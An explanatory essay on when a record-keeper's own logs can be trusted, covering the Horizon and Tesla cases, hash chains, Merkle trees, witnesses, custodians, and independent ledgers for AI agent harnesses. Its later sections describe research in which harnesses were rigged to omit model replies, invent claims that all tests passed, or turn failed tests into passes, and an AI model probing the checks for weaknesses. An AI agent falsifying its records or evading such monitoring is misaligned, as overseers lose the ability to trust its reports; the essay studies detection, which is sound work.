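In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It used the term "Horizon cases" for those in which the prosecution depended on Horizon's reliability and there was no independent evidence that money had gone missing. The court held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made a fair trial impossible in those cases and had made the prosecutions an affront to justice. In a number of them, nobody appeared to have obtained the ARQ data. In the three appeals that failed, the court found that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the prosecution.

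Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in a single Act, which became law on 24 May 2024. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. That volume covers the human impact and compensation, and leaves the causes of the failures to later volumes.

Reform of the presumption has been slower. In January 2025 the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* invited evidence on what should replace or qualify it. The call has since closed. The accompanying press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, accepted that Horizon had exposed the presumption's limits. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, published after the inquiry's first volume, still described the presumption as current law and called for urgent reform.

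Nearly every prosecution now involves a computer, and the Law Society of Ireland reports the ministry's concern that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove every device was working. Probable Futures, an academic group that responded to the call for evidence, proposes three tiers of scrutiny, with the most for complex probabilistic systems and less for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. The group would also move the burden of proof to the prosecution. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a breath-testing device with an approved design is very different from a national accounting system with a private list of known errors.

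### Benavides v. Tesla

Horizon's records were wrong, but the defendants could not show that they were. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the record was useful to both sides, and they disputed whether Tesla had it.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Finding out whether Autopilot had detected the parked vehicle, and what it did next, depended on data the car had recorded.

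Within minutes of the crash, the car packaged its video and sensor data, sent the file to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the file. The police had kept the car's Autopilot computer, and the plaintiffs obtained a copy of its memory. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that a hacker known as greentheonly found the missing data in that copy, along with traces showing that the car had sent it to Tesla. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore used the recovered material in his account of the crash. Tesla then located the file on its own servers.

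Tesla's lawyers denied intending to hide it and called the company's handling of the request clumsy. But a mistaken "we don't have it" had the same effect on the plaintiffs as a dishonest one, and they could rebut either only because a trace had survived outside Tesla's control.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla's share roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The verdict concerned the car's design and warnings, so it is not a finding that Tesla concealed data. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the system, and said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

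### When is it reasonable to accept the keeper's record?

The rules and cases together suggest four conditions for accepting a keeper's own records. First, the keeper made the record routinely, before the dispute. Second, someone with the power to correct the record would have been harmed by an error in it, and so had a reason to notice one. Third, the other side can get the underlying data and the list of known faults, and can afford to examine them. Fourth, where the stakes are high, something outside the record supports it, such as cash that is actually missing or a reply that comes straight from a bank. A small claim between parties who trust each other may need only the first two conditions, but a criminal conviction should need all four.

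Horizon met the first condition, which is partly why its figures looked convincing in court. It failed the second because the Post Office stood to gain from false shortfalls. A shop usually pays for its own accounting errors, which gives it a reason to keep accurate records, but when Horizon showed a false shortfall, the subpostmaster paid and the Post Office received the money. Horizon failed the third condition because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the audit data and the error list, and the fourth because prosecutors went ahead without independent evidence of a loss.

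The record in the Tesla case was thoroughly routine, because the car made and sent it automatically within minutes of the crash. The third condition failed because the plaintiffs had to rely on the company's word about what it held while it was defending itself against their claim. The memory in the wrecked car later met the fourth condition and helped make up for the failure of the third.

The refund log also meets the first condition. It is weaker on the second than an ordinary sales ledger, because a customer who receives $400 too much is unlikely to complain. But the retailer loses that money, and would probably find R4 if it compared its log with its bank account at the end of March. An outside checker who wants to rely on the log should ask whether anyone made that comparison, and ask the bank for the same list.

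## What does a tamper-evident log prove?

Courts and auditors give weight to records made routinely, before any dispute. That only helps if nobody has changed the record since, and editing an ordinary log file leaves no trace in it. In June, an administrator at the retailer could change R3 in the database from $150 to $90, leaving nothing for the outside checker to notice.

Most agent logs seem to have this weakness. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) checked the official documentation of eleven tools that record what agents do and found none that cryptographically protects its stored records against editing. NovaFabric is a rival system, so Seyedkazemi Ardebili had a reason to look for this weakness, but anyone can check the finding against the same documentation.

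A tamper-evident log can't prevent the edit either. Its design lets a checker detect that someone has made one.

### Chaining the refunds together

Most designs start from a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The refund log would look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of the 64 characters of a real SHA-256 hash:

| Entry | Contents | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
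|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R1, 3 March, $80 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 1 | R2, 10 March, $150 | 7c1e | b84f |
| 2 | R3, 15 March, $150 | b84f | 2da9 |

Suppose someone later changes R2 to $50. The checker's software hashes the altered entry and gets e360, but entry 2 still contains b84f, so she knows someone has changed one of the two entries. To hide the edit, that person would also have to replace b84f with e360 in entry 2. This would change the hash of entry 2, so they would have to update entry 3 as well, and so on to the end of the log.

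The last entry has no such protection, because no later entry contains its hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the final entry. In the refund log, the final entry is R3, the only one that broke the rule.

The chain in the table also lacks R4, which bypassed the logging code, but every link is correct. Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured a gap of this kind in tests of NovaFabric. The system's checks rejected all three types of tampering, and it recorded every expected call to a model or tool. But across ten scenarios, its records covered only about 65% of the required evidence, because it doesn't yet capture some types of event.

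### Who could rebuild the chain?

Computing a hash doesn't require a secret key, so anyone who can overwrite the whole log can alter R2, recalculate the hashes that follow, and leave a chain that still passes verification.

If the retailer signs each entry, an intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered R3. They could still delete R3, since entries 0 and 1 form a valid signed chain on their own.

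The retailer has the key, so it can change R3 to $90, recalculate the hash and sign again. It could do the same with any log it signs itself. *The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026), which proposes a format for agents' records, treats signatures as stronger than hashes that the operator computes, on the grounds that signatures put evidence outside the operator's control. That seems right only once somebody else has a copy of what the operator signed.

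Schneier and Kelsey (1999) dealt with a narrower threat, an intruder who takes over the computer that writes the log. In their scheme, the computer uses a new secret key for each entry. It derives each key from the one before with a one-way function and then erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in on 20 March finds only the current key and can't forge the entries from earlier in the month. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this approach's limit, that nobody can trust what the computer writes after the break-in. The scheme also does little against a retailer that kept a copy of the first key, because the retailer could derive all the others.

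### A checkpoint in someone else's hands

The checker can catch the keeper rewriting the log in the same way as the auditor who received a hash in April. On 31 March the retailer could send the checker a checkpoint, a signed message stating that the log has three entries and that the latest hash is 2da9. If the retailer rewrites R3 in June, the chain will no longer end in 2da9, and the checker can show a court two incompatible versions, both signed by the retailer.

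The checkpoint would not show her the original text of R3's entry; she would need a copy of the entry for that. It also would not reveal any edits the retailer made between 15 March, when the agent paid R3, and 31 March, when she received the checkpoint.

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a way to prove when a digital document existed. If a service simply notes the date on which it receives each document, nothing stops it from colluding with a client to claim a false date. Haber and Stornetta therefore proposed chaining the hashes of clients' documents together. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert it among entries whose hashes other people already held.

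Somebody still has to preserve a few of those hashes where the service can't alter them, a condition that Haber and Stornetta state in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*. The company Surety has used the method since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 pointing out Surety's current hash in *The New York Times*. A newspaper suits this purpose well, even though its publisher knows nothing about the documents, because Surety can't recall the copies that libraries and readers have kept.

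A public blockchain can do the same job more often. Bindschaedler and colleagues published test checkpoints on a network built on top of Ethereum. From the results, they estimated that covering 100,000 events, with a checkpoint every 100 events, would cost $2.30 on that network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, the operator would have up to 100 seconds to alter an entry before its hash became public. The dollar figures depend on assumed fees and exchange rates, but they suggest that frequent checkpoints need not be expensive.

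According to the same paper, options cheaper than a blockchain are good enough in many cases. Storage that can't be overwritten may be enough for an internal audit, and two companies that trust the same time-stamping authority can use that authority. The paper considers a blockchain worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust. With any of these options, an operator can delay its checkpoints, so someone outside has to notice when one is late.

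### Merkle trees and short proofs

A checker has to follow a hash chain link by link. To connect the first of a million entries to the latest hash, she needs a 32-byte hash for each later entry, about 32 megabytes in total. If she receives the entries themselves, she also sees the details of every other customer's refund.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. Software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. Suppose five more refunds follow R3 in April, making eight entries:

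```
                    root
               /            \
           ABCD              EFGH
          /    \            /    \
        AB      CD        EF      GH
       /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
      A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

A, B and C are the hashes of R1, R2 and R3, and D to H are the hashes of the April refunds. AB is the hash of A and B joined together. The checkpoint now contains the root and the number of entries, signed by the retailer.

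An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose the checker has R3 and the April checkpoint. The retailer sends her the hashes D, AB and EFGH, and she works upwards:

1. She hashes R3 to get C.
2. She hashes C with D to get CD.
3. She hashes AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. She hashes ABCD with EFGH and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If they match, R3 was in the log that the checkpoint summarised, exactly as she received it. The retailer can't invent three hashes to make an altered R3 fit, because it would have to find inputs that produce a root it has already published. She learns nothing about the amounts of the other seven refunds.

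The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one entry in a log of a million is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof lets a checker use two checkpoints to test whether the later log begins with the whole of the earlier one. The March checkpoint covered three entries, so its root was the hash of AB and C. The retailer sends C, D, AB and EFGH. The checker first hashes AB with C and checks that the result is the March root. She then calculates the April root from the same AB and C, plus D and EFGH. If both results match the checkpoints, the retailer has added to the March entries without changing, removing or reordering any of them.

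Seyedkazemi Ardebili credits Crosby and Wallach (2009) with the tree structures that make both kinds of proof short. Certificate Transparency, the public log system for website certificates, later used such trees at internet scale.

### Split views and witnesses

A retailer could pass all these checks and still keep two logs. R3 is $150 in the first, which matches the customer's bank statement, and $90 in the second, which satisfies the auditor. The retailer signs checkpoints for both logs and shows each person only one. This is called a split view, and neither the customer nor the auditor can detect it alone, because each log is consistent with itself.

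In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree exposed any of ten forked logs, but comparing the logs with a published checkpoint exposed all ten. The customer and the auditor could also expose a fork by comparing their checkpoints with each other. Two checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots, both signed by the retailer, would be strong evidence that the retailer had signed two versions of the log.

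An ordinary outside time stamp doesn't prevent this trick because, as Clifford points out, it doesn't show whether the operator also created a different record and discarded it. The retailer could have both versions time-stamped on 31 March, wait until it knows what the dispute is about, and present the more convenient one.

Customers and auditors rarely compare checkpoints, so some designs give the task to witnesses. *The Agent Record* (2026), an individual's draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has not adopted, describes one such design. A witness regularly fetches the latest checkpoint, verifies its signature and uses a consistency proof to compare it with the last one it fetched. If both checks pass, the witness adds its own signature and publishes the result where the log's keeper can't write. This makes a second version of the log hard to maintain,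 but the witness has no access to the refunds themselves and can't confirm that one happened.

A careless witness may add no assurance. The first time a witness sees a log, it has no earlier checkpoint to compare, so it cannot tell an honest keeper from one that has just rewritten everything. Under the draft, verifiers should therefore not count that first signature as proof of continuity. A keeper might also try to make the witness treat the log as new by renaming it or, if the keeper has access, by deleting the witness's stored data.

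The checker also needs to obtain the public keys independently. Otherwise, a forger can generate a new pair of keys, sign a false log with the private one, and send the public one in the same file. Every signature will verify, but this proves only that the file is internally consistent. Two outside reviewers of the software behind IETF's *Agent Record* draft each found a place where it relied on keys supplied with the log. A later internal review found an error in the arithmetic for very large trees that let a forger pass off false inclusion and consistency proofs as valid. The maintainers disclosed and fixed these defects, but nobody independent had yet rebuilt the verifier from the written specification.

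### The crash window

All these protections apply only after an entry exists. Suppose the retailer's server loses power just after the agent pays a refund. An operating system normally holds new data in memory for a short time before writing it to disk, so the refund may go through while its log entry is lost.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) shows why cryptography can't remove this gap. If software approves an action before its record is safely on disk, a crash in between can erase the record but not the action. The software can avoid this by forcing the record to disk first, but then every request has to wait.

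He measured the cost with RuntimeGuard-AI, a prototype that checks a request against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. These are the results on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four worker threads:

| What the software does before it answers | Requests per second | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy and keeps no record | 1,717,597 | 0.001 ms |
| Also signs a record, but leaves it in a memory buffer | 27,193 | 0.14 ms |
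| Also forces each record to disk | About 242 | 16 ms |

Forcing each record to disk cut the number of requests the prototype handled by a factor of more than 100. Extra workers did not help, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. Each write took about 4 ms, so a request typically waited about 16 ms with four workers and about 32 ms with eight. Some databases reduce this slowdown by saving several waiting records in a single disk write, but Beshane did not test this method.

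The slow setting would be fast enough for the refund agent. At 242 requests a second, the retailer could process about 21 million refunds a day, and a customer would not notice a delay of 16 ms. A service that screens tens of thousands of messages a second might have to choose between buying more machines and accepting that a crash will lose some records. In the faster setting, the receipt is at least marked as issued before the record reached the disk, so nobody can mistake it for a guarantee that the record was saved.

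A receipt also lets its holder challenge the keeper. If the retailer's system issued one for a refund, the customer could later demand the matching entry and a proof that it is in the log. IETF's *Agent Record* draft treats a receipt with no matching entry in later checkpoints as evidence that the keeper left something out. A receipt wouldn't have helped with R4, because the agent bypassed the code that would have issued it.

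Beshane acknowledges several limits of the prototype. An earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI reported performance that the released software did not reproduce, and he rebuilt the software and limited his claims to those he could test. His measurements cover one simple policy on one machine, with no network delays. The prototype can't detect an administrator who replaces the code, keys and logs together, or who restores an older but valid copy of the log. It needs an outside observer to detect split views, and it misses any action that bypasses the checking code. It also accepts whatever identities the calling software reports for the user and the AI model.

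### What changes when a third party holds the log?

A witness holds only checkpoints, while a custodian receives every entry, or at least a hash of each one, as the events happen. When the firm in Zhao's email case lost an hour of its authorization log, a custodian with full copies would still have had the missing entries.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general standard for such an arrangement, known as SCITT ("Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust"). The IETF published it in June. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof like the one for R3, and anyone with the service's public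 key can check it without contacting the service.

The standard was written with software supply chains in mind, where a statement might list the components of a program. Others now want to use it for agents. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists 39 related drafts and standards. One from April, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), makes the agent's operator the issuer and calls the transparency service an "Evidence Custodian". The operator must submit a signed record of each payment, contract, credit decision or other action with significant outside effects. The custodian must be independent of the operator and have no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves. Emirdag considers the guarantees void if one organisation plays both roles.

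Such a custodian can attest to when it received the record of R3 and that nobody has changed it since. That would stop the retailer from rewriting R3 in June. It would also make a late entry obvious. If the retailer discovered R4 in April and submitted it then, the record could give the true March date of the payment, but the receipt would show that the record arrived in April.

The custodian can't confirm that the record was true, because it did not see the payment. If the retailer's software had recorded R3 as $90 from the start, the custodian would have stored $90. Birkholz and colleagues state that issuers may make false statements, by accident or on purpose, and that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. Emirdag likewise says the evidence does not show whether an action was correct or legal.

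Another draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), is more ambitious. Its first goal is to assure readers that a recorded conversation is the one that took place. Signing and registration can't provide this on their own, for the reasons given in the SCITT standard, which Birkholz also co-wrote. The draft therefore also looks to remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software a machine has loaded.

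Omissions also remain a problem. Emirdag wants omissions to be detectable and relies mainly on numbered records. But numbering can't be used to detect an action like R4, which was never recorded. The draft also lets the custodian number records as they arrive, in which case a record that the operator never sends leaves no gap.

As a partial remedy, Birkholz and colleagues suggest that people who rely on statements reject any that lack a receipt from a service they trust. If the retailer's payment company refused to pay refunds without a receipt, the agent would have had to register R4 before paying it through that company. The payment company would have to enforce the rule, which would not cover other ways the agent could send money.

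### Who pays the custodian?

Emirdag's definition of independence does not cover who pays the custodian. The obvious customer is the operator, which would put the custodian in much the same position as a financial auditor paid by the company it audits. A custodian with no stake in any single refund may still want to keep the retailer's business.

Some kinds of misconduct by a custodian can be detected regardless of who pays its fee. A custodian that wanted to help the retailer could delete R3, replace it, or backdate a new record. Haber and Stornetta worried about this kind of collusion, and the same defence works here. If independent witnesses countersign the custodian's checkpoints, or the checker already holds a receipt for R3, the custodian can't change what it has registered without detection. The operator can also register each record with two services, so that both would have to collude.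 Without such precautions, Emirdag concedes, an operator and a custodian acting together could invent, suppress or alter evidence without being detected by people who rely on that custodian alone.

Cryptography helps less when the custodian has to use its own judgement. The custodian may notice that the retailer's records have started to arrive hours late and have to decide whether to tell anyone, or it may have to decide whether a customer's lawyer can see the records when the retailer objects. Emirdag wants outsiders to be able to verify records without the operator's cooperation, but also requires the custodian to restrict access to people with permission and a suitable purpose. The contract between the custodian and whoever pays it will probably determine who qualifies. An outsider who expects to rely on the custodian should therefore ask for a right of access in that contract before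 any dispute begins, or pay for part of the service.

### What each arrangement establishes

| Arrangement | What it establishes | Would it expose a later change to R3? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | What the keeper now presents as its record | No | Whether anyone has changed, added or removed entries |
| Signed hash chain, with the keeper holding the key | The holder of the key signed these entries in this order | Yes, if someone without the key edited it; no, if the keeper did | Whether the keeper rebuilt the chain, or someone removed the latest entries |
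| Checkpoint held outside | The entries it covers existed by the time the outsider received it, and match the log the keeper produces now | Yes, if the change came after the checkpoint | Earlier edits, the original text of a changed entry, and split views unless people compare checkpoints |
| Custody by an independent third party | When the custodian received each entry, and that the entry has not changed since | Yes, and a full copy would show the original | Whether the entry was true, whether the operator submitted every action, and whether the two colluded |

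## How can an outsider find what the record omits or invents?

An independent custodian holds only what the retailer sends, so R4 is missing from its copy of the log too. To find R4, the checker needs a second writer, an independent party that makes its own record of the same events as they happen. For a refund, the obvious second writer is the company that processes the retailer's payments. It has to record each refund to move the money, whether or not the agent's logging code runs.

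### Comparing two records in both directions

Suppose the payment processor gives the checker a list of every refund from the retailer's account in March. Suppose also that someone at the retailer has changed R3 from $150 to $90 in the log and added R5, a refund that nobody paid.

| Refund | Retailer's log | Processor's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | $80 | $80 | The records agree |
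| R2 | $150 | $150 | The records agree |
| R3 | $90 | $150 | Someone changed the log |
| R4 | No entry | $400 | The log omits a refund |
| R5 | $60 | No entry | Someone invented a refund |

The checker has to compare the records in both directions. If she only looks up each log entry in the processor's list, she finds the problems with R3 and R5 but misses R4, which isn't in the log. If she only looks up each of the processor's payments in the log, she finds R3 and R4 but misses R5, which the processor never paid. R3 turns up both ways because the log records a refund of $90 and the processor's list shows $150.

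Zhao requires at least this two-way comparison as evidence that an agent's log includes every external action. The records also need a shared identifier for each action and details such as its recipient. Operators can't assume that a standard will require those details. Zhao points out that a current IETF draft on agent authorization lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not its recipient or other details. A log that met only this minimum might list R3 as "refund" without the amount, so the checker could not see that the amount was wrong.

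A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove misconduct. A refund the agent makes late on 31 March may reach the processor on 1 April. An employee might have paid R4 from the same account. But the checker now knows that the $400 payment exists, and the retailer has to explain it.

### Sixteen frameworks, each with one writer

Dai and colleagues tested this approach on AI agents in *Hearsay*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks to see whether any keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Most of the frameworks were tools for writing software, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

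None of the sixteen frameworks does. Thirteen keep no append-only log. The other three keep one that the framework itself writes, and one of these also computes a checksum over its log.

An AI model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line supporting each one. A second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave partial credit to the last. Two people rechecked a sample of judgements about other features, but not the ones about outside verification. They agreed with 26 of 33, just below the 80% minimum that Dai and colleagues had set, so the paper makes no claims about those other features. Both AI models could have overlooked something, but if they did, a framework's developers could easily refute the finding by pointing to the code.

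Dai and colleagues then tested whether a hash chain would reveal omissions or inventions. They added one to the record kept by aider, a coding tool, and rigged aider to write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the AI model. In another 14, it added an invented statement that every software test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the false records had not changed since aider wrote them.

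### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

Even if a log can't be verified from its own contents, an experienced reader might notice that something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five agent harnesses each attempt 14 software repairs twice, for a total of 140 runs. Three AI models then read the records and tried to name the fault the agent had been working on. Each model also received the output of a failing test from before the run and the changes to the code at the end.

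For a second test, the researchers made altered copies of 115 records, each with one change, such as a missing message, an invented one, or a failed test that appeared to have passed. They refined the changes until a strong AI model couldn't reliably pick out the copy when it saw both versions side by side. Groups of three people also read each record.

| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
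|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records helped the AI models diagnose faults. With only the finished code, the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs. But they were poor at noticing when a record was false. Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall and still missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but mainly because it flagged so many records as false, including two in five of the genuine ones.

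The AI models had to quote the passages they relied on and identify which had support beyond the agent's own words. They also overstated the share with such support, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks an AI model to review an agent's log should therefore not rely on the model's judgement that the log is well supported.

### A ledger outside the harness

Any harness has to send requests to an AI model and act on its surroundings by running programs and changing files. Dai and colleagues recorded activity at both points in a separate ledger that the harness could not edit. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions, as the checker did with the refunds. The program found the omission or invention in all 28 false aider records.

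The second recording point matters because a harness can give false information to the model as well as the reader. In another experiment, a rigged harness changed failed test results into passes before they reached either the model or the record. The ledger of model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the record. The other part of the ledger held each test's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the harness changed a failure into a pass, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. Similarly, a record of what the refund agent told the model it had paid is no substitute for a record of money leaving the account.

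The strongest test used 84 new runs of three harnesses, driven by GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for comparing the records before any of these runs. They also confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the recording software, so it could not contact the model unobserved. They made 66 altered records from these runs. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations and reported no invented or changed entries in the 84 unaltered records.

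The program would also raise no false alarms if its comparison rules were very loose. To rule this out, the researchers used it to compare 199 unaltered records with ledgers from different tasks, and it found mismatches in all 199.

### Why false alarms are a problem

In an earlier test on 115 altered records, the comparison detected 109 of the alterations. But it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals under the exemptions Dai and colleagues had named beforehand.

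The program needs exemptions because a harness may properly record text that the ledger of model traffic lacks. For example, when a run ends, the harness may record the last tool's output without sending it back to the model. The researchers had named this exemption for one record format, then found that two more formats needed it. After they added this and other exemptions, false alarms fell to one. The additions look reasonable, but the researchers wrote them after reading the records, so the result is a poor guide to how the program would do on unfamiliar records.

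The 84-run test is better evidence because its exemptions were already set. The researchers later repeated it with two more harnesses under the same rules. The comparison again raised no false alarms, this time in 56 unaltered records, and detected 52 of 56 alterations. An AI model that knew the rules also tried to invent entries the comparison would miss, and found a weakness that the researchers then repaired.

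Even a low rate of false alarms matters if false records are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 records, of which 10 are false. At the rate in the earlier test, the program would flag about 320 honest records along with nine or ten false ones. No false alarms in 140 records is a far better result, but a sample that small can't rule out a true rate of about 2%. That rate would still produce about 20 false alarms, twice the number of false records, and somebody would have to investigate each one. There would probably be more false alarms with a new record format, at least at first.

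### SWE-agent's missing tool calls

Dai and colleagues also found gaps that they had not created. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, notifies the model and requests a single call, but it saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection in its record.

GPT-5.5 sent SWE-agent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing from the saved records. The gaps affected 19 of 28 runs. Most of the missing calls came from replies that contained several calls, and others included a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept. Across all the harnesses, the researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

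SWE-agent's saved records omit the calls it rejected. It did not carry out those calls, so the omission doesn't hide any completed action, but a reviewer checking whether an agent tried to open a forbidden file would miss an attempt made in a rejected reply. Reading the records more carefully would not help, because they look complete and orderly.

### Who keeps the second record?

The ledger in these experiments is independent of the harness, but in ordinary use it would belong to the operator. An operator could change both the harness's record and the ledger so that they match. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest, then look for a copy that the operator doesn't control.

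The company that provides the AI model may have its own record of the model calls. For the 84 runs, the researchers retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and each matched the ledger exactly. An outsider who doubts the operator would want to get these copies directly from the provider, as an auditor gets a confirmation directly from a bank. The copies might be incomplete, though. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, although all of these matched. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, there is no outside provider to ask.

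The tests were also limited. All 14 tasks involved software, and no run lasted more than seven minutes. The comparison can't verify the prompts that a harness writes. If someone changes the final tool output of a run, the ledger has only the exit code to compare it with. To their credit, the researchers recorded their predictions for the later experiments before running them, and report that 45 of 59 held as written. None of the experiments tested whether an agent had followed an organisation's policy. They show that a second record can expose a false or incomplete log, and a checker needs to know about such faults before she applies any policy to the log.

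She also needs a program to do the comparison. When Dai and colleagues simply gave the AI readers the ledger along with the record, they were hardly any better at naming the fault. Much of what the readers quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words.

### Receipts from the service that receives the action

An operator's own ledger won't satisfy someone who doubts the operator. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent deals with should write the second record instead. If the refund agent used this protocol, called Sello, a refund would work as follows:

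1. The agent sends the payment processor a request with an authorization token. The token contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, the person or firm for whom it acts.
2. The processor pays or refuses the refund. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
3. The processor encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it with its own private key.
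4. It publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log whose checkpoints independent witnesses countersign.
5. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, verifies the signatures and decrypts the contents.

The agent and its operator can't forge a receipt because they don't have the processor's key. This would help a shop that hires another company to run its refund agent. If that company's log omitted R4, the shop could still find the processor's receipt.

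The receipts are less useful when the retailer owns and operates the agent. Only the retailer can decrypt them, so an outside checker again depends on the retailer to show her what they contain. She could still count them, because the unencrypted part of each receipt identifies the service that signed it and contains a reference derived from the token. If she found four receipts but only three log entries, she could tell that an entry was missing, provided the retailer had told her about every token the agent used. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts to a regulator as well as the owner, but has not built this.

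The receipt is also limited because it contains a hash of the request, not the request itself. For R4, it would show that a refund took place, but not that the amount was $400 unless the processor chose to add it.

### What if the processor and the retailer collude?

If the processor and the retailer collude, the processor can sign a receipt for a $40 refund or issue none for R4. Figuera acknowledges that no single receipt would reveal this.

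The suggested defence is to collect receipts from several independent services. If an action normally involves three services and only one has issued a receipt, the checker should be suspicious. This makes collusion harder, but Figuera accepts that the protocol can't detect a fabrication if every service takes part. In the refund example, the customer's bank also has a record of the $400. To hide R4 from a checker who could obtain that record, the retailer would need the bank or the customer to cooperate as well.

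Receipts can be missing even without collusion. An agent that uses a service outside the scheme leaves no receipt. The company running the public log might also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would verify. The owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having services send their receipts to several logs.

The main obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. That could change if regulators required receipts, or if payment systems settled only with services that issued them.

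### Making unlogged actions useless

Certificate Transparency deals with missing entries differently. When someone visits a website over a secure connection, the site sends the browser a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that domain. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If an authority issues one for google.com to the wrong person, that person may be able to impersonate Google. Google can't prevent this by checking its own records, because it wasn't involved in issuing the certificate.

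Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs that anyone can search. An authority can still issue a certificate it shouldn't and keep it out of the logs, but a browser can reject any certificate that lacks proof of logging.

Because an unlogged certificate is of little use, nobody has to show that the authority logged every certificate it made. This guarantee holds only where logging is enforced, and in 2015 enforcement was limited. Google's Chrome browser had required logging since January of that year, but only for Extended Validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks.

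### Symantec's 23 certificates

On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a pre-certificate, a preliminary version of a certificate that an authority submits to public logs, for google.com and www.google.com. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google had neither requested nor authorised it, and found it through the logs. The pre-certificate was valid for one day, and Symantec traced it to an internal test.

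On 2 October, Symantec published its *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015), which cited a "comprehensive internal review". Sleevi (2015) reports in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Symantec disclosed 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations, including Google and the browser company Opera.

Google then found several more questionable certificates using only the public logs "and a few minutes of work", Sleevi writes. Google shared the findings with other browser and software companies on 6 October. After another audit, Symantec announced on 12 October that it had found 164 more certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. By Sleevi's figures, this brought the total to 2,645, more than a hundred times the first count.

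The updated report, dated 13 October, still referred to the comprehensive internal review. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* notes that the full scale of the problem took a long time to emerge and that Symantec had to update its "Final Report" many times. All of this could have happened without Symantec lying. The company had good reason to count the certificates correctly once Google was looking, but its own investigation still missed most of them.

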